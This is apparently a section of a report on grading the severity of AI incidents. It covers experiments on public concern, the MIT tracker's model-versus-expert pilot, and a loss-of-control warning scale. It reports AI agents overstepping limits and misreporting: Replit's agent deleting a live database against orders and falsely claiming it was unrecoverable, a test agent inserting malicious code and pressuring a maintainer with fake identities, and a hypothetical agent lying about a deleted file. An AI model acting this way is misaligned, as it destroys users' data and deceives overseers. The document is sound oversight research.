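The best experiments on competing worries about AI tested the reverse effect: whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from harms that are already happening, as critics of such warnings have often said. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different portrayals of AI's risks, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. Participants who had read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.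 Across the study, people worried more about present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of concern about AI to divide up. If people did, the warnings about catastrophe should have reduced their concern about present harms. But reading about present harms might still reduce concern about catastrophe. Present harms were already the greater worry, so concern about them may have been harder to displace. Bias and job losses are also serious, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reading that an email app once suggested "I love you" too often.

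Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, strained relationships and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say the results support this. If they are right, stories about present harms could increase support for AI regulation in general, including rules aimed at catastrophes. However, people could become more concerned about AI overall while becoming less concerned about catastrophe. The messages also describe harms that people fear for themselves or their families, which is rarely true of minor failures such as a bad email suggestion.

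*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that different worries about AI usually reinforce each other, and cites Hoes and Gilardi's result. An earlier essay, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, looked at a period of growing public concern about existential risk and concluded that this concern had probably not drawn attention away from current harms. Like the experiments, the essay does not examine whether attention to small failures distracts from serious ones.

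There seems to be no published experiment on whether hearing about small AI failures makes people less concerned about severe ones. Researchers could easily test this by showing one group a list of severe incidents and another group the same list with thirty trivial ones mixed in, then asking both groups how dangerous they think AI is and how much they would spend on preventing disasters. A third group could see the mixed list with each trivial incident labelled with what might have happened in another setting. Dillon and Tinsley's hurricane experiments suggest that such labels might affect the answers.

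Even a clear result about individuals would not show how political institutions divide their attention. A voter can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can hold hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI systems as human-like, similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open how institutions set their agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented present harms less visible. Both the findings and the argument concern whether attention to catastrophe displaces smaller matters. Researchers could test the opposite claim, that recording small failures draws attention from serious ones, by checking whether agencies that began collecting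 minor incidents went on to open fewer investigations into severe ones.

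## Whether severity can be judged well enough to sort failures

Hospitals in England can read the most serious reports first, but this works only if someone grades each report's severity correctly when it arrives. Reporting thresholds and lighter records for small failures also depend on correct grading. Few researchers have tested whether the severity of AI incidents can be graded correctly, and the most direct test is a small pilot at MIT.

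### The MIT pilot

MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to rate severity, and its staff wanted to know whether models do this as consistently as experts. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how they checked:

1. They picked ten incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), one from each of seven areas of risk and one more from each of the three most common areas.
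2. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports separately. They followed the same instructions as the models and used no outside information.
3. Each reviewer rated every incident for ten types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. This gave 100 pairs of severity ratings.
4. The reviewers discussed their differences and settled on one agreed set of ratings.
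5. Staff compared eight language models with the agreed set.

They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. Each pair of ratings that differ incurs a penalty equal to the square of the gap, so a 2 against a 3 costs one point and a 1 against a 4 costs nine. The total is then compared with the penalty that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (actual penalty / penalty expected by chance)

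A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. The two reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, so their penalty for disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. By the usual convention, this is only "fair" agreement. They agreed more (0.56) on which of the EU AI Act's risk tiers applied.

Kappa can be low even when people nearly always agree, if almost every case belongs in the same category. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was 0.12. Something similar may have happened at MIT. Few incidents cause all ten types of harm, and the tracker's scale gives the lowest rating to any type nobody reported, so the reviewers may have agreed on most of the 100 ratings. But many of those ratings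 would have been easy, and triage depends on the harder ones.

Several models matched or beat 0.31 when compared with the agreed ratings, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 beat it by the widest margins. The two reviewers corrected each other to produce those ratings, which probably contain fewer slips than either reviewer's own, so the models' results are less impressive than they sound. A third expert's agreement with the same ratings would be a fairer baseline.

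Staff also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Averaged over severity and four other classification tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent with itself. Haiku 4.5, one of the best models on severity, was the least consistent overall, at 69%. How a report is classified could therefore depend on which run someone used.

Ten incidents are too few to support firm conclusions. Each incident supplied ten of the 100 ratings, so the ratings are not independent, and a different pair of reviewers might have scored well above or below 0.31. The sample was chosen for variety, so it doesn't show how the models would handle an ordinary month's reports. The tracker has since added three types of harm that the pilot did not cover, including psychological harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study.

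In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the severity ratings of about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two levels. On a five-level scale, a difference of one level can determine whether an archive keeps or discards a case.

### Agreement in other fields

Medicine and computer security have graded severity for much longer, with mixed results. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* found agreement of 0.21 among nurses in South Korea who graded patient safety incidents, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 in two earlier studies. The raters in one of the earlier studies were safety managers, so experience may help. In computer security, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) resurveyed 59 people nine months after they had rated software vulnerabilities, and 68% changed a severity rating. Most participants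 in the main study called the rating system inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

Potential severity, which matters most for early warnings, may be even harder to judge. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists' agreement on how much harm a reply could do was only 0.186, on a different measure where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts.

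Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were applying different but reasonable standards. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Better instructions probably would not remove this kind of disagreement. Coders also reached only moderate agreement on "worst-case" flags in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children.

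Ranking failures by severity may be more reliable than scoring them. The four raters in *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, gave median harm ratings ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the broad categories of harm in almost the same order. A fixed cut-off at 3 would have given very different results depending on the rater, while working down a ranked list would not. However, the raters agreed less on the severity of individual prompts.

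### Harm that is late or hard to see

Some harm appears only after someone has graded a report's severity. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to thousands of families being falsely accused of fraud. Many children ended up in foster care. The AIID's editors could not say exactly when the harm began or ended, and the first wrong accusation might have looked like a clerical error.

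Sometimes nobody notices the event. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Claude's earliest break-in during cybersecurity tests happened in April 2026, but Anthropic found it only in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs. In other cases the developer sees the event but not the harm. If a model gives someone advice on making a weapon, whatever follows happens outside the developer's systems.

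Intangible harm is hard to grade, even with hindsight. Paeth and colleagues write that it can be hard to tell whether such harm occurred or only might have. Clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among the AIID's annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

Severity scales also tend to measure deaths and financial losses better than humiliation or distress. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response to ten cases. In one, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. On the written scale, the incident scored 3 out of 5 for several types of harm and no higher for any, and the procedure had no way to combine the scores.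 Elsewhere, the paper rates the images 4 or 5 in aggregate. The rating evidently depended on whether the researchers applied the written criteria or judged the incident as a whole.

### A minute lost 100 million times

Even perfect grading fails when a trivial harm happens to a very large number of people. Suppose a faulty update to an email assistant costs each of 100 million users one minute:

100,000,000 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 190 years

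That is about 190 person-years, or more than 800 years of full-time work. Yet no single case is more than negligible, so a reviewer could read every complaint, grade each one correctly and discard them all. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its own scale rates single incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up across many events.

Adding up the severity scores would not measure total harm, because the scores are ranks. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) also treats them as ranks in its analysis of the MIT data. Mylius doesn't claim that a given score means the same amount of harm in different categories. To measure the total, an archive would need the number of people affected and a unit of harm such as minutes or dollars.

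Whether 190 years of lost minutes amount to a serious harm is a moral question that we can't settle by arithmetic. The total is longer than two lifetimes, but nobody lost more than a minute, and most people would presumably rather prevent one death. Still, a fault that reaches 100 million people seems worth examining, if only because the next one might take more than a minute from each of them.

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Gomez and colleagues note that EU rules make financial firms combine computer failures that share a root cause, and that one of the thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. The failure that lost each user a minute would affect a thousand times that many people.

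For harms that never stop, one proposal is to watch for a change in the rate, as banks do with fraud. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An alarm triggered by any such case would never turn off, but one triggered by a sharp rise could be useful. But only the developers have the data to set a baseline.

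### Grading by what the behaviour indicates

Another approach is to grade a failure by what it suggests about the system. The Institute for Security and Technology does this for loss of control, in which an AI system strays so far from its limits that people can no longer prevent or reverse the results. It looks for seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Its warning levels depend on where these signs appear and how they combine.

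| Level | Main criteria, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more signs together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
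| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

The levels describe the overall state of risk, but the institute has also used them to classify particular incidents. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete nothing, the agent deletes a file anyway, and the user restores it from a backup in two minutes. The harm is negligible on the scale from Georgetown's CSET, which reserves that level for inconveniences that are "easily remedied". If the failure is graded by what it indicates instead, the grade depends on why the agent deleted the file.

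| What happened | Grade by harm | Warning signs | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent confused two folders with similar names | Negligible | None clearly | None |
| It understood the order but deleted the file to finish its task | Negligible | Pursuit of the wrong goal | 2 |
| It did the same, then said the file had never existed | Negligible | Also deception, self-preservation and perhaps scheming | 2 to 4 |

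Something like the last case happened in 2025, when a coding agent from Replit wiped a live database despite repeated orders to change nothing. According to press reports in the AI Incident Database, it also invented 4,000 users. The institute adds that the agent falsely claimed the deletion could not be undone, and treats this "seemingly minor" incident as a sign of deception, self-preservation and scheming. That may be right, but it is a judgement about motive, and an agent might also say that recovery is impossible because it doesn't know how to recover the data. An investigator would need the agent's logs to tell the difference, and even those might not be conclusive.

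The levels also leave room for disagreement, because the description of Level 4 doesn't make clear whether meeting one of its criteria is enough. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the framework's creators says the jump from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can be reversed. By that test, the lying agent stays below Level 4 as long as its owner can switch it off.

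The Institute for Security and Technology's own use of the scale shows how much it leaves to judgement. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. There was no evidence of harm. The Institute for Security and Technology found three warning signs in the case and considered it the most worrying of those it reviewed, but still assigned that summer's incidents to Level 2. It developed the levels through closed-door discussions, interviews and exercises, and there seems to be no equivalent of the MIT pilot to test whether two analysts would choose the same level.

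### Discarding negligible cases at intake

A rule that discards negligible cases on arrival would throw out all three versions of the deleted file and every complaint about the lost minute. It would also throw out more serious cases that reviewers had wrongly graded as negligible. Keeping a trivial report by mistake takes a little storage and perhaps a few minutes of someone's time, but nobody can regrade a report that has been discarded. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* reclassified patient safety reports when the written description mentioned harm, which was possible only because the health service had kept them.

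Severity is still a sensible way to decide what to read first. People can agree more easily that someone died than that someone was distressed, and Mylius found that his tool differed from human raters less often on harms with numerical criteria. A high threshold based on deaths is therefore less prone to grading errors than a low one that separates negligible from minor harm. This is an advantage of recording only serious failures, although such a threshold still excludes early warnings.

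Reviewers could avoid losing some of those warnings by asking a few factual questions before they set a report aside. Did the system act against an explicit instruction? Did it say anything false about what it had done? How many people use the same feature? Reviewers would probably agree on the answers more often than on a severity score, though that needs testing.

Gomez and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their procedure. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, trigger a response whether or not anyone has been harmed. They modelled this on the international rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. A separate check for near misses flagged an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where the harm was rated only 2 or 3 out of 5 but could have reached 4 or 5.

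Coding agents ignore instructions so often that these questions would select many reports for review. Staff could count the familiar ones and read a random sample of them in full. They should also sample the reports with "no" answers to every question, since that is the only way to find out how often the sorting goes wrong.
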